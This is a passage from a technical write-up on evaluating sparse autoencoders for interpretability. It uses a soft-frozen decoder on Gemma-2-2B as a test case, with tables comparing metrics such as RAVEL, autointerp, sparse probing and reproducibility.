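Much of the dispute depends on why metrics disagree. Averaging them will help if they are noisy measures of one underlying quality, but it will hide real differences if they measure different things. The audit found that metrics barely agree on similar SAEs, which fits either explanation.

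Researchers could test a proposed general score by checking whether it predicts how SAEs rank on a use that played no part in the score. The comparison of autointerp with steering was such a test, and the rank correlation was only about 0.3. Until some score does much better across several uses, people who know what they want an SAE for are safer relying on separate evaluations, but designers and auditors still lack the general measure they need.

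### A soft-frozen SAE as a test case

A framework should recognise an SAE whose directions are mostly random. The soft-frozen decoder is a hard case because it scores nearly as well as a fully trained SAE on several standard metrics. The table uses the BatchTopK version from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. Each of its decoder directions keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value.

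| Requirement | Evidence (soft-frozen against fully trained) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to computation | RAVEL 0.73 against 0.72, explained variance 0.79 against 0.85 | Nearly matches the trained SAE on these tests |
| Recovery of features | No direct measurement possible | Should fail |
| Explanations in both directions | Autointerp 0.88 against 0.90 | Meets one direction, sensitivity not measured |
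| Coverage of the dictionary | Autointerp on 200 of 73,728 latents | Not measured |
| Separation of concepts | RAVEL as above | Matches on RAVEL, absorption not measured |
| Reproducibility | No matching across seeds | Should fail when compared by direction |
| Gain over baselines | Beats the fully frozen decoder on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.55) but not on single-latent probing (0.66 against 0.69) | Mixed |
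| Shared scale | Explained variance lower by 0.07 on both Gemma layers and 0.11 on Llama-3-8B | Not measured, since these gaps have no common scale |
| Precision | Three training runs, but only one for autointerp | Enough for some scores |

It should fail on recovery because of how little its directions can move. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of at most 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction as far as possible towards the feature gives

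$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.996 \approx 0.67$$

This is just below the usual threshold of 0.7, so by that standard the SAE would recover almost none of the model's features. It could still come close enough to them to be useful, which would explain its RAVEL score.

The fully trained SAE might not do much better. After 10% of training, the decoder directions of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. If the similarities stayed that high until the end, the trained SAE would face the same limit. Anyone with the initial and final weights could check this in minutes. If the directions moved too little, the SAE could not have found most of the right features, though a large movement would not prove that it had.

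Reproducibility should fail for a similar reason. Suppose two runs start from unrelated random directions, and in each run one latent turns as far as it can towards the same feature. The learned part of each latent's direction has a length of 0.6, so the similarity between the two directions is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Matching latents by when they fire could give a much higher figure, because the encoder is free to learn. A framework would need to include both comparisons.

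With three runs of each SAE, the standard scores differ in how well they expose the soft-frozen decoder:

| Score | Gap in favour of the trained SAE | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.126 | 0.064 |
| RAVEL | −0.008 | 0.099 |

Korznikov and colleagues count the single-latent gap as significant, but their one-sided test is less strict than the threshold here. Explained variance and probing with five latents both clearly separate the two SAEs. RAVEL had too few runs to detect even a fairly large difference, so its similar scores are weak evidence that the two SAEs are equally good.

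The soft-frozen SAE would probably score worse on description length too. At an L0 of 160, both SAEs need about 3,700 bits per token by the formula, but the soft-frozen one has a larger error. Comparing them fairly would mean raising the soft-frozen SAE's L0 until the errors matched, which would lengthen its description.

Most of the missing measurements for this case would not require training new SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues have already trained three of each kind, and researchers could use these to match dictionaries, measure sensitivity and run the absorption metric.
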